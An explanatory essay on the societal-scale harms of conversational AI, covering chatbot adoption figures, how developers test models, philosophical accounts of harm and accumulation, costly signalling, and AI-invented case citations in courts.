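# Societal-scale harms of conversational AI and what responsible-AI frameworks cover

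## Chatbots, social effects and the documents meant to govern them

A chatbot, or dialogue agent, is a general-purpose AI system that people use by conversing with it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among its main rivals. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a passage and then trained further to answer requests. People use the same chatbot to draft a contract, make sense of a diagnosis or finish an essay, and the developer does not know in advance which task a user will bring.

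Some effects of chatbots fall on people who never use them. Teachers have to mark essays that students may not have written, and courts may have to decide whether a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023) argued in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* that developers were missing such effects because of how they tested their systems. Whether responsible-AI frameworks also miss them is a separate question. A responsible-AI framework is any document that sets out how people should build or use AI responsibly. There are many, and they differ widely in who wrote them and whether anyone has to follow them.

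### How many people use chatbots

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in an interview that the number had reached 1.2 billion a week by early November, and that people run a fifth as many searches in ChatGPT as in Google (Velasco, *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), up from 650 million the previous October (Kanchwala, *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*, 2026).

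These numbers should not be added together, because many people use more than one chatbot and some counts are weekly while others are monthly. They also all come from companies that profit from the chatbots. As a rough check, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%. With about 5.3 billion people of working age, that is a little over 900 million users, which is roughly consistent with the companies' later totals. Microsoft, which also sells AI products, bases its estimates on anonymised usage data from its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and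 parts of China, so the estimate is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as a precise percentage.

For social effects the world total is probably less informative than the spread. Microsoft put usage at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Where seven in ten working-age adults use these systems, a teacher or an employer can assume that the person across the desk does. Where one in ten does, the same assumption would be an insult. People also lean on chatbots more as time passes: OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that they use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. (The data cover individual plans only, so they leave out accounts that an employer or university provides.)

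### How developers test a chatbot

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022 the method behind the first ChatGPT. Paid raters read a prompt and several candidate answers, and rank the answers from best to worst. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to those rankings. For a prompt *x* and an answer *A* it produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *A*), and the developer adjusts it until the numbers predict the raters' choices by this rule:

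P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance. A two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model *r* takes one prompt and one answer as input. Raters can consider third parties, and their instructions may tell them to, but the formula has no term for what millions of other users asked for that week. Feedback after release also concerns individual exchanges. ChatGPT's users could give an answer a thumbs up or down and say whether a second attempt was better, worse or the same. OpenAI used reports of false answers, along with other comparisons, to train the reward models for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

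Before releasing a model, developers also hire experts to try to provoke bad behaviour and report what worked, a practice known as red teaming. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts over six months, including people from economics, law and education as well as chemistry and cybersecurity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this variety but criticise the system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, for giving social effects little room compared with the engineering work on answers to individual users.

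There are also standard tests for bias, toxicity and false statements. In a typical bias test, the tester takes two sentences that differ only in the social group they mention and checks whether the model rates the stereotyped one as more likely. For toxicity, a classifier scores the model's output for insults and hate; OpenAI built its detector for ChatGPT partly on examples labelled by outsourced workers in Kenya. To catch false statements, testers ask the model questions about common misconceptions. Bias tests do concern groups, but testers score sentences about a group rather than observing the group itself.

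Developers have good reason to work this way, because they can generate an answer on demand, score it, compare it with last month's version and train the model to do better. They can't do that with the state of the legal profession. Testing has expanded considerably since 2023, and developers now also check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, which could harm people other than the user. But they still score what the model does on a set task. Usage statistics like OpenAI's come closer to describing society, though they cover what users do and leave out what happens to the people around them.

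### From lists of harms to a criticism of method

Researchers had listed the wider social effects of language models before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues described three dangers within conversations with AI: the system produces offensive material itself, it goes along with offensive or harmful things the user writes, or it gives unsafe advice in an emergency as if it were competent to do so. The same year, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out 21 risks of language models in six areas, one of which covered inequality, job quality, damage to creative work and environmental harm. Developers nonetheless mostly reported what they could test, and they could test for toxic sentences but had no comparable way to test for damage to creative work.

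Wang and colleagues trace this to a particular reading of "human-centred" AI. In the 1980s the phrase meant that designers should treat the human operator as an asset, and in the 1990s designers extended it to people who are affected by a system without using it. They argue that in language model testing it now means only collecting feedback from individual users. Developers therefore assume that one user's reactions represent the communities that user belongs to, and that looking after each individual is enough to look after society.

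They argue that neither assumption is safe, because people behave differently in groups and because the rules people live by are not just the sum of what satisfies each person. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a covering letter and get one that is accurate, polite and better than she would have written. The letter passes every test described above. But if most applicants do the same, employers learn very little from covering letters, and an applicant who spent a weekend writing his own gets no credit for it. A tester who reads conversations one at a time will find no problem, because no single conversation went wrong.

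Wang and colleagues follow the sociologist Gary Alan Fine in defining a *social group* as a collective of persons "characterized by shared place, common identity, collective culture, or social relations". A village is a group in this sense, and so are the speakers of a minority language or the nurses on one ward. For *institutions*, they use the economist Geoffrey Hodgson's definition, "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", and give the family, the state, religion and law as examples. Higher education, with its degrees, examinations and ideas about cheating, is an institution, whereas a particular university is an organisation. Institutions last, and people rely on them to know what to expect from one another, so a sudden change in what students or litigants can do is unsettling. A *social norm* is a rule of behaviour that people follow because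 they expect others to follow it and to think they should.

Wang and colleagues contrast the two approaches on five points:

| | Human-centred, as developers practise it | Social-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis | The individual | Organisations and society |
| Population | Direct users | Direct and indirect users |
| Relations studied | Between a person and the AI system | Between people (colleagues, or employer and employee), and between people and institutions such as law or education |
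| Main tools | Tests with users, and techniques to reduce bias, toxicity and false statements | Ethnography (long, close observation of people in their own setting), research in which affected people take part, and large-scale quantitative analysis |
| Time frame | Mostly short | Short and long |

They care about how ChatGPT's effects are distributed, such as which students have the skill to use a chatbot well and which are more likely to be accused of cheating. They do not want a total of good and bad effects, because asking whether ChatGPT is good or bad for society hides who gains and who loses. That choice reflects values as much as method. A reader who cares most about the overall effect could accept everything they write about the limits of testing and still want the total.

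The critics of human-centred AI admit that not everyone who uses the term holds the view they attack. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already called for AI centred on users, communities and society together. The critics reply that such calls came with little guidance on how to do this, so researchers went back to the problems they had tools for. This seems right as a description of 2023. It also makes the dispute smaller than the two labels suggest, since both sides want much the same thing but lack workable methods.

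The paper's argument is convincing about what the usual tests cannot detect, but much weaker on how large or harmful the undetected effects are. Its evidence is the authors' own reading of press coverage from spring 2023 on a defamation complaint, cheating at universities and confidential data at work, and they chose to look at negative effects. Testing for individual harm also benefits society, because courts have less work when chatbots falsely accuse fewer real people of crimes.

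### Five kinds of framework

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories at three levels: the individual, society and the natural environment. A substantial part of that literature dealt with bias and discrimination, while fewer papers focused on overdependence on AI. They also criticized governments, arguing that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both of 2023, had given too much attention to catastrophic risks, which they considered speculative, and too little to harms already under way. The second criticism does not depend on the first, because a framework that leaves out effects on schools or courts has that gap even if concern about catastrophe is justified.

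To test such charges, one has to know what kind of document is under discussion. The documents fall into five kinds, based on who wrote them and their legal force.

Principles are short statements of values. International bodies write the most prominent ones, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the recommendation on AI ethics of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. They are not legally binding, but governments that adopt them make a political commitment. Most of their influence tends to come later, when people drafting laws borrow their wording.

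Standards are more detailed and tell an organisation what procedures to have in place. Committees of experts, many of them employees of the companies concerned, write them for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, publishes a similar risk management framework. Following a standard is voluntary until a customer insists on it in a contract or a law refers to it. In the European Union, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

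Legislatures pass laws, and regulators and courts can enforce them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law written for AI, but older laws on defamation, data protection and consumer rights also apply to chatbots, usually without mentioning them. A law binds only those within its scope, and in practice only if an authority has the staff and the will to enforce it.

A code of practice translates a law's general duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the EU's code on general-purpose AI, and the European Commission's AI Office ran the process. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the AI Act, while the rest must find another way to show it.

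Company documents are the most varied kind. They include usage policies, which bind customers by contract; descriptions of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec; and safety frameworks, in which a developer states what it will check before releasing a powerful model. The company can rewrite any of them, but a regulator can pursue a firm that misleads consumers about its own practices, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

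A document's legal force is separate from its breadth. A set of principles can mention every institution without being legally binding, and a statute with heavy fines can mention none.

### The order of work

It is safer to decide which social effects count as harms before reading the documents, because a reader who starts with the documents tends to accept their categories. A changed practice is not always a worse one. The next step is to look at the evidence that chatbots are having harmful effects on institutions, on groups and public opinion, and on norms. A reader can then check each clause of a framework for five things: whose harm it names, what triggers it, whether it sets a duty, what evidence it requires, and who must act. Where the framework leaves gaps, the remaining questions are how to assess a chatbot before release and track its effects afterwards, who should set the rules,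 and who should pay to put things right.

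## Deciding whether a social effect is a harm

If a law faculty replaced take-home essays with oral exams because chatbots can write the essays, Wang and colleagues would call this a *disruptive event*, an occasion on which a new system stops an institution's usual way of handling a problem from working. The term is useful for identifying such changes, but it doesn't establish whether anyone is worse off. A reader who counts every disruptive event as a harm will end up defending whatever practices existed in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

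The definition of "harm" matters because liberals since John Stuart Mill have held that harm to others gives the law, or social pressure, a reason to interfere with what people do. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, describe the resulting "scope problem": a definition can be too narrow to cover cases it should, or so wide that it gives a reason to interfere with almost anything.

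A *societal harm* is a setback to a group, an institution or a shared norm that an assessor could not identify from harm to individual users alone. To decide whether an effect qualifies, the assessor has to determine who bears it, what baseline to compare it with, how small contributions add up, who gains while others lose, and whether the standards for judging it have changed.

### Who is worse off

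If chatbots are harming higher education, it is not obvious who the victim is. Students, lecturers and employers can each lose something, but higher education itself is a system of rules, and it is odd to say that rules suffer.

In *What Is Group Well-Being?*, Wiland (2022) sets out four views of how a group's well-being might relate to that of its members. On the reductive view, a group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being, such as the total or the average. On the independent view, there is no direct connection between them, so a company might do well by making money even if its staff are miserable. On the partialist view, a group's well-being depends on both its members' well-being and something else, such as success in the group's mission. Eliminativists think that only individuals fare well or badly and that talk of a group's good is shorthand. Wiland suspects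 that the right answer varies with the kind of group. Eliminativism seems plausible for people waiting for a shop to open, but much less plausible for a family.

The usual objection to collective well-being is that groups feel nothing. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, accepts for the sake of argument that groups are not conscious but denies that this rules out group well-being. Many philosophers think that satisfying a person's desires makes their life go better, even if they feel no different. An organisation that has aims and a way of making decisions seems to have something close to desires, so on that theory it can also do well or badly. Takahashi defends this view only for organised groups and takes no position on others. It would cover a university but not, or not obviously, the speakers of a minority language or the law.

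Someone who thinks all moral claims come down to individuals will still ask what the collective description adds. *On the possibilities of group injury*, which starts from the way people talk about genocide, accepts this challenge and holds that an injury to a group must involve something about the group that matters morally. That requirement seems fair, and some chatbot effects might meet it. If the speakers of a small language all switch to English with chatbots and then with each other, each of them may be content with the change. But nobody can keep a language going alone, and the last fluent speaker has lost something that would not have shown up in a survey of satisfied users. Wiland makes the related suggestion that a person may be worse off simply because a group she belongs to is doing badly.

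An assessor can usually decide whether a social effect is a harm without settling whether a collective can be harmed apart from its members. The assessor can name the people who rely on an institution and say which of their interests it serves, such as a litigant's interest in getting a hearing or an employer's interest in knowing what a degree means. If an institution has changed but nobody who relies on it has lost anything, the change is probably not a harm. Cases are harder when the only plausible victim is the collective. The assessor should then say what shared good is at stake and expect disagreement from people who think only individuals can be harmed.

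### Worse than what

Much of the modern discussion of harm goes back to Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) examines his central counterfactual test, under which an act harms someone only if it leaves that person's interests in a worse condition than if the act had not taken place. The main rival, a historical test, compares the person's condition with what it was before the act. Feinberg also imagines a doctor whose careless treatment helps a patient, but less than proper treatment would have. The patient is better off than he was before and than he would have been without treatment, so calling this harm requires a different baseline, such as the treatment the doctor owed him.

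Whether a social effect counts as a harm can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In a hypothetical small claims court, the wait for a hearing was 10 weeks in 2022. The government then cut the court's budget, and the wait would have reached 20 weeks by 2026 if chatbots had not helped people fill in the forms correctly. The actual wait in 2026 is 15 weeks, the longest the law allows. This is five weeks longer than in 2022, five weeks shorter than it would have been without chatbots, and within the legal limit, so a critic and a defender of chatbots could both cite correct figures.

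Perry argues for the historical test, and one of his reasons applies to a market with several chatbots. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, two separate fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. On the counterfactual test, the person who started one fire did no harm, since the other would have burned the house anyway. Perry thinks this answer is wrong, which seems right. Yet a chatbot developer could similarly argue that students who used ChatGPT would otherwise have used Gemini. An assessor who keeps the counterfactual test can partly avoid this problem by imagining a world without any chatbots, but then cannot tell what a particular company did.

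Perry also agrees with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that a purely counterfactual test cannot distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. For example, a developer that offers no Welsh version has not made Welsh speakers worse off than they were, even if they would be better off with one.

The historical test also has a problem. Someone who stops a patient from recovering leaves him no worse off than he was, yet seems to harm him. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that the body has a natural potential to heal and that the patient has an interest in that potential. He admits that this suggestion is problematic because it comes close to asking what would have happened otherwise. The same difficulty arises whenever an institution that was improving stalls. For example, it is unclear whether a legal advice service's potential to keep growing counts as natural.

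A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show what caused the change. For Perry, harm has to result from a causal process, and in the imaginary court that process was a budget cut, whose effects chatbots softened. He reserves counterfactual reasoning for identifying causes and setting compensation. It seems right to assess institutions in a similar way, by comparing the present with the past to establish that people have lost something, comparing it with a world without chatbots to find out why, and considering what people are owed to decide whether anyone must act.

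Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defends a contextualist account, on which linguistic context helps determine whether a claim of harm is true. His critic Walter Sinnott-Armstrong prefers a contrastivist account, which states the alternative in the claim itself. Norcross thinks their positions are quite close. Stating the alternative is better for practical purposes, because it replaces a claim that nobody can check, such as "chatbots harm the courts," with one that people can, such as "litigants wait longer than they did in 2022."

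### Many small contributions

Feinberg introduced *accumulative harm* in *Harm to Others* (1984). Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* summarises it as harm to a person that many people's actions cause together, when no single action would be enough to cause it. Car exhaust is the standard example, since no single car emits enough to make anyone ill. Kernohan concludes that rights are a poor basis for controlling this sort of pollution and that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests. If this is correct, a framework that protects only individual rights may not prevent accumulative harm, even if everyone obeys it.

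Suppose ten million people each use a chatbot to write one extra letter to a public office, and each letter takes an official three minutes to read. Reading them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 officials working full time for a year. Even if every letter is polite, accurate and justified, other people will wait longer for their cases to be handled unless the offices get extra staff.

*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) describes a different kind of accumulation, in which a chatbot's repeated small slights wear down a single user over months. A tester could find that harm by following one user for long enough, but following one letter-writer, however long, will not reveal the backlog.

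#### Does one contribution make a difference?

The letter-writer can reply that her letter changed nothing, and philosophers have argued for forty years about whether such replies work. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. He also proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

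Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to solve the problem without appealing to sets. He starts with cases that contain a trigger. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases have no effect on how many birds a farm raises and kills, while one in 25 causes a further 25 to suffer. A shopper who does not know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing harm to 25 chickens, which is an expected harm to one chicken. In general, suppose that *n* acts together do harm *B* and a smaller amount of good *g*, and that one of them, nobody knows which, triggers all the harm. The expected value of each act is then

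*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

which is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*. The small chance and the large harm cancel out, and each person should reason as if her own act did its share of the damage.

Other cases seem to have no trigger. In a case Kagan adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each flip a switch that raises the current through a victim by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, although no single switch seems to matter. Kagan denies that such a case is possible. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain. If no switch ever made a perceptible difference, his answer would never change, and he would still deny being in pain after the thousandth. But by then he would say he was in pain, so at least one switch must make a difference he can perceive.

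Kagan adds that the victim might fail to notice the difference between neighbouring settings and detect it only by comparing each with zero. Similarly, a court or school that compares each year only with the last may find no change worth reporting for a decade, so it should keep a record of how things stood at the start.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016) summarises her position that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference, and in others the chance is negligible. She rejects the assumption that an act can help only if it makes a difference. Many people vote to help their candidate win without supposing that one ballot will decide the election, and she thinks they are right to see their vote as progress. The resulting duty is what Kant called an imperfect one. Over time, people must refrain often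 enough from contributing to the harm, but no particular act, such as a single car journey, has to be wrong.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses another of Parfit's examples to test whether we can avoid the question by saying that people should not take part in harmful projects, whatever difference they make. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among ten thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Telling a donor that she would be doing her part persuades her only if she already believes that her pint helps. If doing her part just means showing solidarity, she could keep the water and show it by holding up a banner.

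This dispute is unresolved. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist view that people misdescribe these cases. On this view, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and the expected harm is much the same either way. Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that Nefsky's account of helping does not meet the conditions Nefsky sets for other people's solutions.

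For chatbots the dispute matters less than it might seem, because it concerns people who each control one small act. A developer controls a setting that affects every conversation at once. If a change in training makes ten million people slightly more likely to send a letter, the developer has made one decision with one large effect, and it cannot plead that the effect of each letter was too small to count. Users can still make that plea, with whatever force it has, and so perhaps can a small developer among many. (Who should answer for accumulated harm is a further question, which depends on who could have prevented it and at what cost.)

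#### When a rare harm meets a large number

Rare harms need separate treatment, because each of them is complete in itself. Suppose that a chatbot has ten million users, and that over a year each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering some definite loss, such as missing a legal deadline because of bad advice. The expected number of victims is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000

A test of whether the chatbot is safe for a typical user will pass it, since 999 of every 1,000 users are fine. A larger trial may also miss the problem. If 200 people try the chatbot for a year and their risks are independent, there is about an 82% chance (0.999^200) that none of them suffers the loss. The developer would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and somebody would still have to recognise that the missed deadline was connected to the chatbot.

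Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued against Parfit that probabilistic risk assessment is a better way to treat supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. It suits this example, because anyone who misses a deadline will notice the harm. But multiplying the risk by the number of users does not measure severity, and 10,000 briefly annoyed people would matter little. The missed deadlines are also individual harms, and they become a societal harm only when they begin to affect how courts treat late claims or whether people trust legal advice. The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the chatbot saves one user in 500 from missing a deadline, it helps 20,000 people, and someone has to decide whether that makes up for the 10,000 missed deadlines.

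### Gains for some, losses for others

Wang and colleagues reject subtracting harms from benefits to get a net total, both because it is impractical and because it hides who gains and who loses. In their discussion of false statements by chatbots, for example, prominent people are likely targets but can usually afford lawyers. A job applicant whose prospective employer asks a chatbot about her may never learn what it answered.

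An average can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Wiland takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, illustrated here with added numbers. In one population, 100 people each have a well-being of 5. In another, 99 people each have a well-being of 2, and a man called George has 402. The second population has the higher average, 6 against 5, although everyone in it except George is worse off than anyone in the first.

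A deeper objection comes from the deontological view. As Keating (2018) sets it out in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, morality concerns how people should relate to one another, and the distinction between persons is fundamental. Avoiding harm then takes priority, because harm is especially bad for the person who suffers it. On this view, the chatbot's saving 20,000 people does not compensate the 10,000, who are different people and were never asked whether they accepted the exchange.

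A consequentialist can answer that refusing to add up gains and losses does not avoid the choice. Releasing the chatbot means accepting the 10,000 losses, and withdrawing it takes help away from the 20,000. An explicit sum at least shows how the decision-maker valued each loss. The sum can also account for distribution by giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose a million users each gain one unit of well-being, and 10,000 people with little money or education each lose 60. The plain sum is a gain of 400,000 units, but if each unit counts double for the people who lose, it becomes a loss of 200,000. The disagreement is then about how much extra weight to give, which people can debate openly.

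This is a good reply to the claim that sums must hide inequality, but a weaker one to Keating, because giving a person's loss double weight still trades it for someone else's gain. The two sides can agree on more than they usually do if they separate whether an effect is a harm from whether to permit it. The missed deadline is a harm to the person who missed it, whatever the total comes to. Perry's account supports this, since he rejects Feinberg's idea that even one person's interests add up to a single overall interest. An assessor can therefore record gains and losses group by group without choosing a moral theory. Only the decision about what to do requires one, and calculating a net sum too early mostly discards information that everyone needs for that decision.

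### When the standards change too

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed standard of judgement, but when AI changes social norms, that standard may change too. Suppose most people start writing their condolence letters with a chatbot. Many people in 2026 would find this cold, but by 2040 they might think it considerate to take the trouble to get the wording right, and find it strange that anyone ever minded.

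Philosophers of technology use the term *techno-moral change* for cases where a technology alters the moral beliefs and practices by which people would judge it. Tsjalling Swierstra helped establish the idea, and John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have since described the mechanisms. A technology can, for instance, give people new options, change how much effort a choice takes, or shift what people in a relationship expect of each other. A condolence letter from a chatbot involves all three. It is a new option that takes less effort and so shows less care, and the bereaved may eventually stop expecting any effort.

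This could lead to relativism. If the practice is wrong by the standards of 2026 but acceptable by those of 2040, and neither set of standards has authority over the other, then no change in norms could be a harm once people have got used to it. A developer could escape any charge of harm by waiting for people to adjust.

An older dispute about law and morals helps here. The English judge Patrick Devlin argued in the 1960s that a shared morality holds a society together, so the law may suppress vice much as it suppresses subversion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted that a society needs some shared morality but denied that it needs to keep the one it has. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, sides with Hart and adds that whether a moral change is subversive depends on how people bring it about. They may legitimately change norms by arguing, persuading and living openly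 by their own convictions, but not by force or fraud.

Feinberg's distinction lets a critic assess a change in norms without deciding whether the new norm is better. But it fits chatbots imperfectly. Nobody campaigned for automated condolences or forced them on anyone. The old norm weakened because breaking it became easy and hard to detect. Passing off a chatbot's letter as one's own comes closer to fraud, but it stops deceiving people once everybody suspects it. Feinberg admits that legitimate moral change is an obscure notion, because morality has no constitution with rules for amending it.

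A more useful reply to the relativist is that describing how beliefs change does not commit anyone to approving of the result. People can get used to things that are bad for them. An assessor can ask what the old norm did for people and whether anything does it now. For example, a handwritten condolence letter showed a widow that someone had spent an evening thinking about her husband. She has lost little if friends now visit or telephone instead, but if nothing has replaced the letter, she has lost something she could describe, even if people in 2040 approve of the change.

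This will not settle every case, because people may also stop valuing what the norm used to protect. If a change is bad only by the old standard, and nobody living under the new one can point to a loss, then the norm has changed and it is too early to call the change a harm. People who are confident that the old standard was right will find this conclusion weak. But the alternative is to judge social changes by the moral opinions of one's own decade, which has a poor record.

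### The checklist, and a case

An assessor can put the procedure as a few questions:

- Who relies on this institution, group or norm, and what have they lost?
- Are they worse off than before, than without chatbots, or than they are owed?
- Does the loss appear in one conversation, or only when one counts many?
- Which groups gain, which lose, and can the losers do anything about it?
- Would people who live by the new norm also recognise the loss?

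One example is the law faculty that replaced its essays with oral exams. Its students and staff rely on it, as do the employers and clients who need to know whether its graduates understand the law. Students now get less practice in sustained writing, which is a real loss for future lawyers. Without chatbots the essays would probably have continued, so chatbots are a cause of that loss, although the faculty chose the remedy. Students are owed a fair assessment and decent training, but not essays in particular, and the faculty could have them write under supervision.

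No single student caused the switch from essays to oral exams. The first few who handed in a chatbot's work changed nothing, but suspicion eventually became widespread enough for the faculty to act, much as in Kagan's example of the butcher. The extra staff time can also be calculated. Giving 300 students a 20-minute oral exam with two examiners takes 200 hours of staff time, while marking their essays at half an hour each takes 150.

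The move from essays to oral exams affects students unequally. Students who wrote their own essays gain because they no longer compete with those who did not. Students who stammer or are working in a second language may lose marks for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of the law. For them the change is a harm unless the faculty makes allowances, even if most students are better off. Norms may also shift, so that lecturers come to regard oral exams as the better test. The students who lose marks would still have a complaint that those lecturers ought to understand.

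So the faculty has caused some students avoidable harm and placed a modest burden on its staff, but employers can still learn what they need to know from its degree. It has changed a great deal without suffering much damage as an institution. If a neighbouring faculty had kept the essay and gone on awarding marks that no longer showed who understood the law, it would look just as it did in 2022, but there would be a much stronger case that it had been damaged.

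## Finding effects on institutions

Searching for harm through disruptive events tends to miss institutions that keep using a check that no longer works. Wang and colleagues took their events from the press, and each pointed to a real strain on an institution. But journalists mostly hear about institutions that notice a problem and react. A law faculty that switched to oral exams is therefore easier to find than one that kept its essays, where nothing happened that anyone would report.

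An assessor can catch more by starting from the institution:

1. State what the institution does for the people who rely on it.
2. Find the signal or check that it depends on to do this.
3. Ask whether a chatbot makes the signal cheap to produce or the check easy to pass.
4. See what replaces it, and who pays for the replacement.

The first step works best with a narrow answer. For example, "employers can take a law degree as evidence that its holder understands a statute" points to the essays and exams behind the degree, while "universities educate people" is too broad to help. The third step can often be done in an afternoon with a chatbot, before any scandal occurs. The fourth usually needs data, and people who agree on the first three steps often disagree on the fourth.

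The procedure misses effects that don't involve a signal losing its value. In 2023, for example, three Samsung engineers put company material, including source code, into ChatGPT, and Samsung later banned its staff from using ChatGPT. Passing secrets to an outsider had always taken a deliberate decision, but with a chatbot it felt more like using a spellchecker. Disruptive events are still a good way to find cases like this.

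### How a signal loses its value

A *costly signal* is evidence of effort or ability that people trust because it is hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such signals work, using education as his example. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is but can see whether the applicant has done something that able people find easier than others do. If the difference in difficulty is large enough, only able people will do it.

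Suppose employers hire freelancers for a small job through a website. Half the freelancers are able and would do work worth £300, and the rest are weak and would do work worth £100. Employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. An able freelancer needs £50 worth of time to write a letter tailored to the job, while a weak one needs £250 worth because he has to read up on the subject first.

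| | Able freelancer | Weak freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | £300 | £100 |
| Cost of a tailored letter, by hand | £50 | £250 |
| Pay minus letter costs, before chatbots | £250 | £100 |
| Cost of a tailored letter, with a chatbot | £5 | £5 |
| Pay minus letter costs, with chatbots | £195 | £195 |

Before chatbots, an employer could pay £300 to anyone who sent a tailored letter and £100 to everyone else. The able freelancers wrote letters to earn the extra £200, and the weak ones did not, because the letter would have cost them more than it brought in. In general, the letter separates the two groups as long as

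cost to the able < extra pay < cost to the weak

With a chatbot, every applicant can write the letter for £5, so they all do. Employers then learn nothing about an applicant from the letter and pay everyone the average, £200. Applicants still include the letter because anyone without one would look weak.

One able and one weak freelancer together now keep £390, up from £350, because they spend £10 on letters instead of £50. Spence showed that signalling can waste effort, and a chatbot that ends the waste does some good. It does harm if employers then give hard jobs to people who cannot do them, or have to buy a more expensive substitute for the letters. A trial would reveal who is able, but at £40 per applicant, testing both freelancers would cost £80. That is more than the able one used to spend on a letter, and the employer would pay it instead of the applicant.

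A signal can still work when it becomes cheaper to produce. If the chatbot had cut the cost to £5 for able freelancers but only to £205 for weak ones, the letter would still have signalled ability. The assessor therefore has to check whether people who lack the ability can now produce the signal for less than it earns them.

### Invented citations in court

In countries such as the United States and Britain, much of the law that judges apply is in earlier judgments. Judges do not have time to read every case a lawyer cites, so they partly rely on the lawyer's word. This used to be fairly safe, because inventing a convincing judgment took more work than finding a real one and could end a lawyer's career. Now a lawyer who uses a chatbot can cite a convincing but invented judgment by accident.

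The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers cited at least six judgments that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions. When the court asked about the judgments, the lawyers handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

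Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, counts court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put his count at 129 cases in the spring of 2025. It had risen to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

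The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", which is fair, since American courts alone take in tens of millions of cases a year.

The decline is less certain than it looks. Working back from the November total using the quarterly figures gives about 1,630 cases by mid-May, but the database held only 1,455 then. Charlotin must therefore have added well over a hundred older decisions since, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

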